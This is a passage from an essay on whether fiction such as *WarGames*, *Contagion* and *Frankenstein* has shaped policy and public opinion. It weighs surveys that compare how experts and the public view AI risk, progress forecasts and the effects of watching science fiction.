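The journalist Fred Kaplan describes Reagan's response to the film in *Dark Territory*, his 2016 history of cyber war. Reagan watched it at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. A few days later, at a White House meeting about missiles, he put his notes aside and described the plot to advisers and members of Congress. Then he asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could really happen. Vessey looked into it and reported about a week later,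 "Mr. President, the problem is much worse than you think."

In September 1984, fifteen months after the film opened, Reagan signed a directive, NSDD-145. It warned that outsiders could tap or break into the computer and telephone systems the government relied on, and it gave the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications, a leading role in protecting them.

This is a good example of using fiction well. Reagan asked someone who could check whether the film was accurate. He didn't treat it as evidence, and he doesn't seem to have assumed it was true. His approach was very close to what Wei Dai recommends and to what astronomers did with Clarke's Spaceguard.

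*WarGames* influenced policy only because some people already knew that its plot was plausible. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had published a warning about the same weakness in 1967, but officials largely ignored him. The film's writers consulted Ware while working on the script, and he told them the plot was plausible. His warning reached the president through the film, sixteen years after he published it. Some security agency officials had wanted more power over computer security for years and would probably have got some kind of directive eventually, but the film seems to have made it come sooner.

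In the summer of 1983, when *WarGames* was released, news broke that a group of young hackers from Milwaukee had got into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. In 1984 Congress passed the first federal law against computer crime, and a House committee's report on the bill mentioned *WarGames* as a realistic picture of what a home computer could do. The film and the news about the hackers came so close together that nobody can really separate their effects.

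The policy did not last in its original form. Many members of Congress disliked the idea of a spy agency overseeing civilian computers, and in 1987 Congress passed a law that gave most of that job to a civilian agency. *WarGames* had helped bring the problem to the president's attention, but it had not prepared anyone for the argument over who should fix it.

Washington responded to the break-in in *WarGames* because that was the part of the plot the president happened to ask about. The film is also a story about AI, in which officials put a computer in charge of the missiles because they don't trust human officers to fire them, and the computer can't tell a simulated war from a real one. That part was far less realistic than the break-in, and neither NSDD-145 nor the 1984 law dealt with it.

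### Genetics and the Frankenstein problem

With genetics, people usually blame fiction instead of thanking it. The stories came first. Mary Shelley published *Frankenstein* in 1818, and Aldous Huxley published *Brave New World*, in which factories hatch human beings in different grades, in 1932. Scientists began splicing genes between organisms only in the 1970s. By the time *Jurassic Park* filled cinemas in 1993, nearly everyone in Britain or America must have come across some version of the story of a scientist who makes life and loses control of it.

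British newspapers were soon writing about "Frankenstein foods", and by 1999 supermarkets were removing genetically modified ingredients from their own products. Shelley's novel mainly supplied a word for the headlines. It was already 178 years old when two British chains began to sell a clearly labelled purée of modified tomatoes in February 1996, and the purée sold well. A month later, after years of official assurances that beef was safe, ministers admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef. The public learned from this not to trust the government about food, and didn't need a novel to make it suspicious.

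Media researchers Emma Hughes and Jenny Kitzinger studied how people in British focus groups used fiction when discussing biotechnology. Participants used film titles as shorthand for worries that would otherwise take several sentences to explain. But they did not treat the films as forecasts, and they could distinguish fictional plots from actual policy. William Gamson's account of media as a resource for conversation would predict much the same.

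In a later article, *Questioning the sci-fi alibi*, Kitzinger argued that talk of "science fiction fears" can be a way to explain away public concern. If a woman at a public meeting says that embryo research reminds her of *Brave New World*, an official can reply that she has been watching too many films. She may be asking who will own the technology, or who will be allowed to refuse it, and the official has avoided answering. People who complain that the public got its worries about AI from *The Terminator* may be dismissing concerns in the same way, sometimes without meaning to.

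Focus groups can miss the influence of fiction, because people don't always know what has influenced them, and few adults would tell a researcher that a dinosaur film shaped their views on biology. Years of stories about mad scientists could have made participants a little more suspicious of real scientists without anyone noticing. But the groups do show that mentioning Frankenstein is poor evidence that someone takes the story literally.

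British law hasn't obviously followed the stories either. In 2008 Parliament passed a government bill that let scientists create embryos mixing human and animal material for research, although a Scottish cardinal had attacked it for permitting experiments "of Frankenstein proportion".

The older stories were not much help with the decisions people faced. Victor Frankenstein works alone and in secret, and the trouble comes from a single creature, whereas the disputes over genetically modified crops were about labels, weedkillers, patents and the power of a few large companies. *Gattaca*, a 1997 film about a society that sorts people by their genes, was more useful, though it flopped at the box office. In the film, genetic discrimination is illegal but employers do it anyway, which is a shrewd point about how such a law might fail.

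### *Contagion* and the vaccine order

People already knew that diseases spread without learning it from fiction. *Contagion*, Steven Soderbergh's 2011 film about a new virus that jumps from animals to people, came out eight years after the SARS outbreak and two years after a swine flu pandemic. Its makers consulted epidemiologists, and the plot reflects their advice. Characters explain how to calculate how fast a disease spreads, officials trace contacts, a blogger profits from a fake cure, and the government has to decide who gets the vaccine first.

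In February 2021 Matt Hancock, then Britain's health secretary, confirmed in a radio interview that the film Contagion had influenced his thinking about vaccines. He had learned from it that the greatest strain comes after a vaccine exists, when everyone wants it and there isn't enough. He said he had therefore insisted on ordering two doses for every adult and had asked early on for advice about who should get the vaccine first. Press reports added that he had held out for 100 million doses of the Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccine when officials suggested 30 million.

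Hancock also said that the film was not his main source of advice and that serious epidemiologists had helped to make it. Retellings of the story tend to leave this out. He was speaking when Britain's vaccination programme was going very well and much of his handling of the pandemic was under attack, so he had reason to present himself as far-sighted.

A minister who had never seen *Contagion* could have arrived at the same order, since Britain has about 53 million adults and two doses each comes to 106 million. Nobody knew in the spring of 2020 which vaccines would work, so the government also spread its orders, and by the end of the year it had arranged to buy more than 350 million doses of seven different vaccines. The film may well have made Hancock quicker to see that there would be a scramble, and more stubborn in meetings. If so, it was valuable, because being early mattered a great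 deal.

*Contagion* also did little for readiness before 2020, although ministers and the public had been able to watch it for more than eight years. The official inquiry into Britain's response concluded in 2024 that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic", because its plans were mostly about influenza, which is not the virus in the film. Many people watched *Contagion* only after the outbreak had begun. According to its studio, Warner Bros., the film ranked 270th among the company's older titles in December 2019 and second in the first months of 2020.

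The film may have helped some of those viewers understand contact tracing sooner, or made them warier of miracle cures. It may have misled others about the danger. The virus in the film kills about a quarter of the people it infects, many times the share that COVID-19 killed, and viewers who expected bodies in the street might have decided, when they saw none, that the alarm was exaggerated.

### The stories nobody remembers

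All these stories are famous in debates about fiction and risk because something happened afterwards, which is a bad way to choose them. Suppose film-makers produce a hundred films, each about a different danger, and governments act on ten of those dangers within a few years for reasons unrelated to the films. Anyone looking back will find ten films that seem to have changed policy and will overlook the other ninety, because there is no anecdote to tell about them.

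Many dramas about nuclear war have been forgotten. Overpeck names more than a dozen films and television dramas on the subject, including *Twilight's Last Gleaming* (1977) and *Radioactive Dreams* (1985), and nobody claims that *Radioactive Dreams* made a president more cautious. Even scholars sometimes assume without measurements that such films affected audiences, though they may be right. Overpeck quotes Garth Jowett, who admitted that it was unclear whether early nuclear films had worked as propaganda, but then insisted that "they must have had an effect on the audience".

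A fair count would also include dangers that governments dealt with without a famous story to warn of them. In 1987 countries signed a treaty to cut back the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and it is among the most successful environmental agreements ever made. No well-known novel or film had prepared the public for the danger, but scientists had found the hole and companies had begun to develop substitutes.

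The anecdotes also tend to be about one powerful person. A story can matter by influencing such a person, and in Reagan's case it may have brought forward a national policy. But unlike most viewers, Reagan could ask a general to spend a week finding out whether *WarGames* was realistic. What those other viewers concluded about computers is unknown. A leader can also be moved by a silly film as easily as by a careful one, and is unlikely to volunteer that in an interview afterwards.

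| Story | Did it come first? | Did it reach many people? | Did opinion or policy change? | Was it accurate enough to help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The World Set Free* (1914) | Yes, by about 30 years | Unclear | Public opinion unknown; it helped to make one physicist secretive | Right about the scale of the danger, wrong about the bomb |
| *The Day After* (1983) | No | Yes, about 100 million in one night | Mental images and mood changed for some weeks; policy views did not | Yes on the aftermath, no help with prevention |
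| *WarGames* (1983) | No, an expert had warned of break-ins in 1967 | Yes | Policy changed, probably sooner than it would have; public opinion unknown | Yes on break-ins, no on the computer in charge |
| *Frankenstein* and later genetics stories | Yes, by generations | Yes | No clear effect | Mostly not |
| *Contagion* (2011) | No | Yes, many of them only in 2020 | Perhaps one vaccine order | Mostly, though its virus was far deadlier |

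## Where experts and the public differ on AI

People who say that science fiction misled the public about AI usually mean that the public disagrees with the experts, and they assume the experts are right. Clarke trusted experts less, and in his 1962 nonfiction book *Profiles of the Future* he collected confident scientific predictions that had turned out to be wrong and sorted them into two kinds.

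A failure of nerve happens when someone has all the necessary facts but won't accept what follows from them. One of Clarke's examples was Simon Newcomb, an eminent American astronomer who argued, shortly before the Wright brothers flew, that no combination of known materials, machinery and forces could carry people long distances through the air. The Wrights then did it with known materials and a petrol engine. By Clarke's account, Newcomb conceded that a flying machine might just be possible, but said it couldn't lift a passenger as well as the pilot.

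A failure of imagination happens when an expert reasons correctly from what is known but doesn't allow for a vital fact that is still undiscovered. Clarke's example was Ernest Rutherford, whose "moonshine" remark set Leo Szilard thinking about chain reactions. Every nuclear reaction Rutherford knew how to produce took more energy than it gave back. He died in 1937, a year before chemists in Berlin split uranium.

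Clarke's first law covers both failures. When a distinguished but elderly scientist says that something is possible, "he is almost certainly right", and when he says that it is impossible, "he is very probably wrong". Clarke added that in physics, elderly means over thirty. But Clarke had gone looking for mistakes, so his examples leave out scientists who were right to call something impossible, such as those who rejected perpetual motion. Isaac Asimov later added the corollary that if the lay public fervently supports an idea that elderly scientists denounce, the scientists are probably right.

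It isn't obvious which of them applies to AI. The public and the experts disagree about several things, and the experts are more alarmed about some of them.

### Seventy-one futures

The most detailed comparison comes from Germany. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compares the views of 1,100 people, recruited to resemble the German population, with those of 119 academic AI experts, most of whom also lived in Germany. Each person saw 15 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, picked at random from a set of 71 that ranged from "promotes innovation" to "destroys humanity". They rated how likely each one was, how risky for them personally, how useful, and how good or bad overall. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100.

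On average, the experts thought these futures more likely than the public did (25 against 13), less risky (19 against 35) and more useful (15 against −5). Both groups rated them as bad overall, the experts only slightly so (−4 against −20). The averages depend on which futures the researchers chose to list, so the differences between the groups are more informative than the scores. The researchers describe most of these differences as small.

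Some of the gaps on single statements are much bigger. These are the four largest gaps in expected likelihood in each direction:

| Within ten years, AI ... | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| is humorous | 44 | −18 |
| prefers certain groups of people | 67 | 13 |
| improves our health | 69 | 20 |
| supports me as a helper in my tasks | 87 | 39 |
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 |
| leads to personal loneliness | −22 | 26 |
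| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | 18 |
| has its own consciousness | −52 | −11 |

The public gave a higher likelihood than the experts to only 21 of the 71 statements. Several of those with the largest gaps resemble film plots, including, in order, an AI that is conscious, one that is omniscient and one that considers humans a threat. This pattern could support the view that Hollywood shaped the answers. But loneliness has the second-largest gap, and an AI that "makes society lazy" comes soon after the film plots, and neither idea owes much to films like *The Terminator*. Brauner and colleagues suggest that dystopian media are part of the explanation, but their survey of the public didn't measure what people watched.

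The public's score of −20 for AI destroying humanity is on the unlikely side of the scale. People did lean towards expecting a loss of control, while the experts leaned against it.

The figures for single statements are also rough. With 119 experts rating 15 statements each, only about 25 rated any given statement, so an expert average could easily be 20 points off by chance. Some of the German public's answers make little sense if taken literally. On the scale from bad to good, people rated AI supervising their private lives (−51) worse than AI destroying humanity (−43), though presumably none of them would prefer extinction to surveillance. The researchers accept that quick ratings of short statements reflect emotional reactions more than careful thought, and perhaps surveillance felt more real to people than extinction.

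The two groups also agreed more than the table suggests. When one group thought a statement was likely, the other usually did too (a correlation of 0.73, where 1 would be perfect agreement), and they agreed even more closely about which futures would be good or bad (0.86). Experts ranked misuse by criminals as the most likely item on the list, and the public ranked it second, just behind self-driving cars.

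### American experts and American adults

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger comparison. The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts in the second half of 2024. It found the experts by listing authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences.

The experts were far more optimistic than the public: 56% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. About half of the public (51%) felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 15% of the experts. When asked whether AI would cause major harm to humans, 35% of the public thought it extremely or very likely, compared with 20% of the experts, and nearly half of the experts thought it unlikely. Respondents could have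 taken "major harm" to mean a robot uprising or widespread phone fraud, so we can't tell from this question whether they had films in mind.

Some of the experts' optimism may come from their own prospects, since 76% expected AI to benefit them personally. Among the public, 24% expected to benefit and 43% expected AI to harm them. Both views are reasonable, because someone who presents papers at AI conferences will probably benefit more from AI than a supermarket cashier. About three-quarters of each group expected AI to reduce the number of cashiers.

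Experts and the public gave much more similar answers when McClain and colleagues asked about government regulation. Around six in ten adults and 56% of experts worried more that regulation would not go far enough than that it would go too far. Most people in both groups had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly. The two groups hardly differed on regulation, though we might expect the public to want far stricter rules than experts if films had given it an exaggerated idea of the danger.

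Later polls suggest that Americans' worries are mostly about ordinary life. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) found that about half of adults expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively and forming meaningful relationships. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a September 2026 poll in which Americans were hopeful about AI in science but worried about jobs, and wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Euronews' *Fear of AI job loss outweighs AI job creation excitement, study finds* (2026) reported similar anxiety about work the same month.

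By then many experts also wanted to slow AI development. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had signed in July, warned of "a real risk" that AI would advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing AI development.

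Experts may have moved toward the public's view since 2024, but it is hard to tell from this evidence. The surveys used different questions and different respondents, and people who sign a public statement are not a random sample.

### Experts against experts

Comparing "experts" with "the public" hides how much the experts disagree. In the *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2,704 researchers estimated the long-run effect on humanity of machines that could do everything people can. The median chance they gave to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 9%. For an extremely good outcome, the median was 10% and the mean was 23%. A journalist could quote an optimist, a pessimist or someone in the middle from this group and accurately call any of them an expert.

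Experts' views also differ by sex and employer. In the Pew survey, 63% of male experts but only 36% of female experts expected AI to be good for the country, which puts the women closer to the public. Experts were more optimistic than the public by 41 points among men and by 24 points among women, so the fact that most AI experts are men does not by itself explain the gap between experts and the public. Among experts at universities, 60% lacked confidence in the conduct of companies, compared with 39% of those in private business.

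In July 2026, foreign policy experts disagreed about nearly everything AI might bring by 2035, but they agreed that governments were failing to keep up, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*.

### Who has been right?

Nobody can say yet whether the public or the experts are right about the dangers of AI. The ten-year period in the German survey has years left, and the twenty-year period in Pew's has barely started. But forecasters have also predicted how fast AI would improve, and many of those predictions can now be checked.

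Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts about AI, including his own. The general public and superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting world events, underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, but someone who assumed that whatever they promised in six months would take six to eighteen months would have predicted well.

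Some forecasters greatly underestimated how fast AI would progress in mathematics. In 2025 Todd predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. This was more than most forecasters expected, but by September 2026 AI had reached 94%. In December 2024 more than a thousand AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median estimate was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about how fluids flow, in September 2026. Another, the Riemann hypothesis, whose proof Plus Maths described, was proved in November. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who predicted this. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 prediction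 "pure fantasy".

Most of these errors look to me like what Clarke called failures of nerve, because the facts were available. Todd explains that AI had been improving faster since 2024, but he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a rate between the old trend and the new one. He also misread the early scores. If a score doubles at regular intervals, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so a system that scores 4% may be much closer to success than it looks.

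Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, similarly argues that the forecasters who did well owed their advantage largely to following the graphs to their conclusions, "even if they sound sci-fi". Fiction may have done some harm here by tempting sensible people to discount forecasts that resemble films, which would have been a mistake over these 18 months.

By Todd's scoring, the public expected too little of AI in practical abilities such as mathematics and programming, which counts against the usual complaint that films made people expect too much. In the German survey, however, the public sometimes expected more than the experts did. It gave a likelihood of 44 to AI independently writing scientific articles, while the experts gave 19. AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October 2026, so the public's estimate looks closer to right. Perhaps people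 who had seen many clever machines in films found the idea natural, or perhaps they didn't know how hard it was.

Todd's scores are limited because he chose which forecasts to discuss and relies on benchmarks that companies work hard to do well on. Most forecasters also correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment or economic growth by now. Nardo finds that the technical predictions in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a much-admired forecast from 2021, mostly held up, while those about politics and culture mostly didn't. Being right about how fast AI will improve is therefore weak evidence of being right about how much harm it will do, because the harm depends heavily on what governments, companies and criminals choose to do with it.

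### Knowledge, speed and values

There are at least three disagreements mixed together in these surveys, and a story might do something different to each.

One difference is over how AI works and where people encounter it. In the Pew survey, 79% of the experts thought Americans interacted with AI several times a day or more, but only 27% of Americans thought they did. Nearly all of the experts had used a chatbot, compared with a third of the public, though the public's share must be much higher by now. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) mentions a British survey in which a quarter of the participants associated AI mainly with robots.

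The German figures don't support the assumption, often made by experts, that a public which knew more would worry less. The experts were much surer than the public that AI would favour certain groups of people, probably because they know that a system trained on records of past decisions tends to repeat the prejudices in them. They were also surer that criminals would misuse AI, and thought such misuse even worse than the public did. Brauner and colleagues cite one study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw AI as riskier, and others in which people who knew more trusted it more. So teaching people how AI works might change what they worry about without making them worry less.

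A carefully written story could help with this. Some viewers learned from *Contagion* how officials trace an infection, and they could learn how an AI comes to favor some people over others from a film about a polite program that keeps refusing loans to one part of town. Such a film would be harder to sell than *The Terminator*. Readers also pick up false facts from stories as readily as true ones, as the experiment with the capital of Russia showed, so a careless film could widen the gap between experts and the public.

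Clarke had most hope that fiction could help with the disagreement about speed. In *Profiles of the Future*, he claimed that perhaps only one in a hundred science fiction readers would make a reliable prophet, but that nearly all reliable prophets would be readers or writers of science fiction. He offered no data for this, and he was hardly neutral. Still, it is plausible that someone who has spent years imagining machines that do research will find it easier to believe a graph that points to such machines, so fiction might help people overcome a failure of nerve like Newcomb's.

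A story can't establish when a technology will arrive. The studio's three-decade promise for *2001* was far too early for HAL, and anyone who believed it would have expected AI too soon, whereas the forecasters Todd scored expected it too late. The exception is *AI 2027*, a narrative scenario in which AI improves extremely fast. By one estimate that Todd cites, real progress has run at 70–90% of the scenario's speed, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts he considered. But it was written by forecasters using trends and data, so its success is little evidence of how well novelists can forecast.

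The disagreement about values is different because neither side has to be mistaken. In the Pew survey, 57% of the public were highly concerned that AI would weaken connections between people, compared with 37% of experts. In Germany, experts rated AI deciding on medical treatments fairly positively (39), while the public rated it negatively (−15). Two people could agree on how such a system would work and when it would arrive, and still disagree about whether a doctor should decide.

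It is unclear how much experts and the public differ in their values. When Brauner and colleagues compared individuals, benefits influenced experts' overall judgment of AI about three times as much as risks did, and the public's about twice as much. This suggests that experts care less about risk. But when the researchers compared the 71 statements, risk carried almost the same weight in both groups. The experts may have seen less risk and more benefit in the same futures, in which case much of the apparent difference in values is a disagreement about facts.

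Changing how fast people expect AI to advance probably won't settle the disagreement either. In the 2024 analysis of the same German answers, perceived risks and benefits together accounted for 96% of the variation in how good or bad the public thought each future would be. People's estimates of how likely each future was made no significant difference. On this evidence, a film that convinced its audience that AI doctors were coming next year wouldn't change how much they liked the idea.

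A film could still show what it would be like to be the patient, and it need not be aimed only at the public. Engineers who expect to benefit from AI may find it hard to imagine being in the patient's position, and a good story might help them more than another opinion poll would.

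## Surveys and interviews on science fiction and views of AI

Few researchers have asked the same people about both science fiction and AI, which they need to do to find out whether the fiction shapes people's views. The main surveys also date from before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Most people had little experience of AI to compare with science fiction films when the surveys were done.

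### What people think of first

In *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal reported a survey of 1,078 people from a British online panel, weighted to match the population. They asked those who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend, and 622 answered. Of these, 42% gave a plausible description, such as a computer that learns or makes decisions, while 25% mentioned robots. Thirty-six people wrote little more than "scary" or "creepy". Only 14 mentioned fiction, and none of them named *2001*.

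Americans brought up fiction more often. In March 2020, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues asked 1,936 adults for the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI (*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). About 11% gave an answer from science fiction, including 35 people who named *The Terminator* or Skynet and 10 who named HAL or *2001*. That spring, Nader, Toprac and colleagues asked 1,222 Americans to describe AI in one word, and 37% said something like "robot" or "android" (*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, 2022).

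The many mentions of robots in these surveys are hard to interpret. A respondent who says "robot" may be picturing the Terminator, a robot in a car factory or a robot vacuum cleaner, and the answers don't show which.

Very few people thought of HAL by 2020. If Clarke still influenced what the Americans surveyed thought about AI, it was probably through later films that borrowed from his. When Nader and colleagues asked about *2001* directly, 44% of respondents called its portrayal of AI realistic and 35% called it unrealistic. Although the film's computer kills four astronauts, only 19% thought the portrayal was negative, while 21% thought it was positive and most of the rest saw a mixture. Perhaps viewers remembered HAL's politeness or hardly remembered the film. The ratings look rather unreliable, since 29% also found the AI realistic in *Men in Black*, a comedy about aliens.

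### Knowing a story and expecting it to come true

Cave and colleagues also showed people eight short statements about what AI might do, based on common stories about intelligent machines. They asked people whether they had heard each idea before, how they felt about it, and how likely they thought it was. For feelings and likelihood, the table counts only people who chose one of the three points at the relevant end of a ten-point scale.

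| AI might ... | Had heard it | Excited | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| make daily life easier | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% |
| improve medicine so much that we could live forever | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% |
| strengthen our military power | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% |
| become the perfect friend | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% |
| make us over-reliant and replace people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% |
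| enable computers to become more powerful than us | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% |
| please us so well that we prefer it to people | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% |
| make us more machine than human | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% |

Only the first two drew more excitement than concern. Even the perfect friend worried more people than it excited.

People didn't simply expect whatever they had heard about most, as the first and last columns show. Fewer people had heard about AI weapons than had heard that computers might become more powerful than humans, but more people expected the weapons. They may have reasoned that armies usually buy any weapon that works.

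Cave and colleagues label the statement about powerful computers "Uprising", but its wording doesn't mention a rebellion. A respondent could have called it likely because computers already beat people at chess, without imagining a rebellion. The researchers also didn't ask respondents what they watched, so none of these answers can be linked to films.

In the survey, 62% of respondents said they did not feel able to influence how AI develops. One asked, "Who is going to ask me?" This may matter more for public readiness than how people imagine robots, because people who think nobody will listen have little reason to work out what they want.

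British people have since become more familiar with AI, but their views of it have not become much more positive. According to RTA's *Public Attitudes to Data and AI, Wave 4* (2024), a government survey, nearly everyone had heard of AI and most adults said they could explain the term. Trendall (2024) reports in *DSIT survey on public's attitudes to AI reveals 'fears and concerns'* that the public's associations with AI were still mostly negative.

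Nader and colleagues came closer to testing the influence of films. They asked people where they got their information about AI, and almost as many named entertainment (560) as the news (572). Those who named entertainment were no more likely than others to think that AI could take over the world.

They also asked whether entertainment portrays AI realistically. Among those who said yes, 24% believed AI could take over the world, compared with 19% of those who said no. The researchers call this difference statistically significant, but on those figures alone it could easily be due to chance. Most of the larger differences do not fit the idea that films frighten people. Those who found the portrayals realistic were less likely to think that AI could replace human jobs (54% against 69%) or carry out surveillance (45% against 59%). Excluding the undecided, 83% of those who found the portrayals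 realistic were optimistic about the future of AI, compared with 64% of those who did not.

But people can find a film realistic without having been influenced by it. Someone who already believes that AI could take over the world will naturally find *The Terminator* realistic.

### Fans of science fiction like AI more

*Artificial intelligence*, an article on the University of Delaware's news site UDaily, gives an early result from the survey that Brewer and colleagues ran in March 2020. Among Americans who often watched science fiction, 67% wanted to do more to develop AI, compared with 55% of those who didn't watch it. Frequent viewers were also more likely to expect AI to benefit society. Brewer found this "particularly fascinating", given how badly AI often behaves in the films.

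American researchers have found similar patterns for other technologies, including therapeutic cloning, gene editing and robotic space probes, though a study of "killer robots" suggests the opposite. In February 2024 researchers asked 1,015 American adults about uploading a human mind to a computer and about terraforming, or changing another planet so that people can live on it. Both technologies were still entirely speculative, and Clarke had used versions of both in his novels of the 1950s.

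Survey respondents who watched more science fiction were more supportive of mind uploading and terraforming. The survey divided viewing into four levels, from less than a few times a month to nearly every day. Each step up was associated with 0.31 points more support for mind uploading and 0.16 points more for terraforming, on five-point scales. Frequent viewers also thought that terraforming, but not mind uploading, was somewhat more likely to happen.

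Viewers' absorption in science fiction accounted for nearly all of the link between watching it and supporting terraforming, as the theory of narrative transportation would predict. Absorption had no clear role in support for mind uploading. Following science news was associated with support for both technologies, more strongly than watching science fiction was.

These results count against the view that decades of dark films have turned their audience against technology. They fit David Kirby's argument that even a frightening film can make a machine attractive, but they fit another explanation equally well.

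### Why people watch it in the first place

Self-selection could produce the same pattern if the people who watch science fiction already like technology. An invented example shows how large this effect can be.

Numbers close to the Delaware figures can arise even if science fiction changes no one's mind. Suppose that 100 out of 200 people are keen on technology, and that half of them watch science fiction, compared with a quarter of the others. Suppose also that 80% of the keen people and 40% of the others support AI, whatever they watch. Of the 75 viewers, 40 keen people and 10 others support AI, which is 67%. Of the 125 people who don't watch, 40 keen people and 30 others support it, which is 56%.

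There is good evidence that a general liking for technology affects what people think of AI. *Conditional Values* (2026), which compares many countries, finds that a general belief in the benefits of science and technology was the strongest predictor of favourable views of AI. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) links Americans' concern about AI to their trust in science and to whether they had used a chatbot. Neither finding shows that people who like technology watch more science fiction, though it seems likely that they do.

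Researchers usually address this problem by comparing people who are alike in other ways. When Brewer and colleagues controlled for age, sex, education, income, politics, religion, reliance on technology and willingness to defer to scientists, among other things, science fiction viewing no longer had a statistically significant link with support for AI. The estimate was still slightly positive, with support rising 0.04 points on a five-point scale for each step up in viewing.

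This probably means that much of the original gap was self-selection, although the two results are not exactly comparable. The 67% and 55% come from a single question about developing AI, while the later analysis combines three questions, including one about banning AI altogether. The 2024 survey on mind uploading and terraforming didn't control for deference to scientists or reliance on technology, so general enthusiasm could explain more of what it found. It did control for following science news, which should capture some of that enthusiasm.

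Adjusting for so many variables can also hide a real effect. If years of watching *Star Trek* taught someone to trust scientists, and that trust made the person favour AI, then comparing only people with equal trust removes part of the show's effect. Clarke told Congress that stories had led people into careers in space, and the adjustment could easily hide an influence of that kind.

Brewer and colleagues also looked for evidence of cause by questioning 1,205 of the same people again in September and October 2020 and checking whose support for AI had changed. People who followed technology news had become somewhat more favourable. Watching science fiction predicted no overall change in either direction. This is better evidence than a single survey, but six months is a short time, and people who had watched science fiction for decades had presumably absorbed most of its influence before the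 first survey in March.

The overall result may hide two opposite effects. Among people who followed technology news nearly every day, the most frequent science fiction viewers were more supportive of AI than non-viewers, scoring 2.89 compared with 2.30 on a scale from 0 to 4. But among the frequent viewers, those who often talked about technology with friends, family or colleagues were much less supportive than those who never did, scoring 1.77 compared with 2.65.

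Brewer and colleagues suggest that news coverage, which was mostly favourable, made the friendly machines seem more believable, while people's conversations focused on the menacing ones. This is plausible, but they didn't record any conversations. These effects, together with a third pattern involving news and conversation, accounted for less than one additional percentage point of the variation in people's answers. For someone who both followed the news and talked about technology every day, the effects of science fiction would roughly cancel out.

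### Sixty students in Budapest

Vicsek and Pinter (2026) studied how people form opinions from films, which a questionnaire can't show. For *Envisioning AI futures*, they interviewed 60 undergraduates in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, for between half an hour and an hour each. They excluded students of science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and anyone who worked in IT. They held half the interviews between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and the other half, with different students, between October 2024 and February 2025.

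The interviewers wanted to separate what students could imagine from what they thought likely to happen. They first asked each student to describe a very bad future involving AI and robots, and a very good one, without worrying about whether either would come true. In another part of the interview, they asked what the student expected to happen.

Students easily came up with bad futures. One described people running from robots with everything in flames, then said it was probably from a film whose title he didn't know. Another answered, "Like the Matrix!" About a third of the students used a title as shorthand like this, expecting the interviewer to know the plot.

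Fifty of the 60 participants mentioned science fiction unprompted, although only 15 said they liked it. Some knew the plots from internet jokes or from other people. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." A survey of how many science fiction films people watch would miss this influence.

Students described good futures in less detail than bad ones. They hoped for better healthcare, or for robots to do the washing up, and many described a slightly more convenient version of the present. Few could think of a film that showed a good future. Those who could named *Star Wars*, *Her* and *Elysium*, although in *Elysium* the rich live in orbit with machines that cure any disease while everyone else lives on a ruined Earth.

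Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap" and attribute it to a shortage of hopeful stories. They may be right, but people might find it hard to describe a good future for anything, not just AI. To show that films about AI cause the gap, researchers would have to ask similar students about the future of, say, cities or medicine and find a smaller gap there.

One student offered another explanation, that a world where everyone is happy doesn't give a writer much drama. If so, hopeful films would be hard to make as well as scarce. Vicsek and Pinter suggest backcasting, in which a group agrees on a future it wants and works backwards to the steps that would lead there. This could prepare the public better than a cheerful film would, because it gives people something specific to ask for. So far, though, it has mostly taken place in expert workshops.

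### What the students expected

Two of the students thought science fiction was highly realistic, and six thought it was entirely unrealistic. Nearly all the others thought the films contained some truth but exaggerated it. Students who thought something like the worst futures might happen typically placed it 100 to 200 years away. The students thought helpful household robots were much more likely.

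One student said that *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner* were the first things she thought of, but on reflection she didn't think the future would be like that. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a very similar point about films that come to mind even though people don't believe them.

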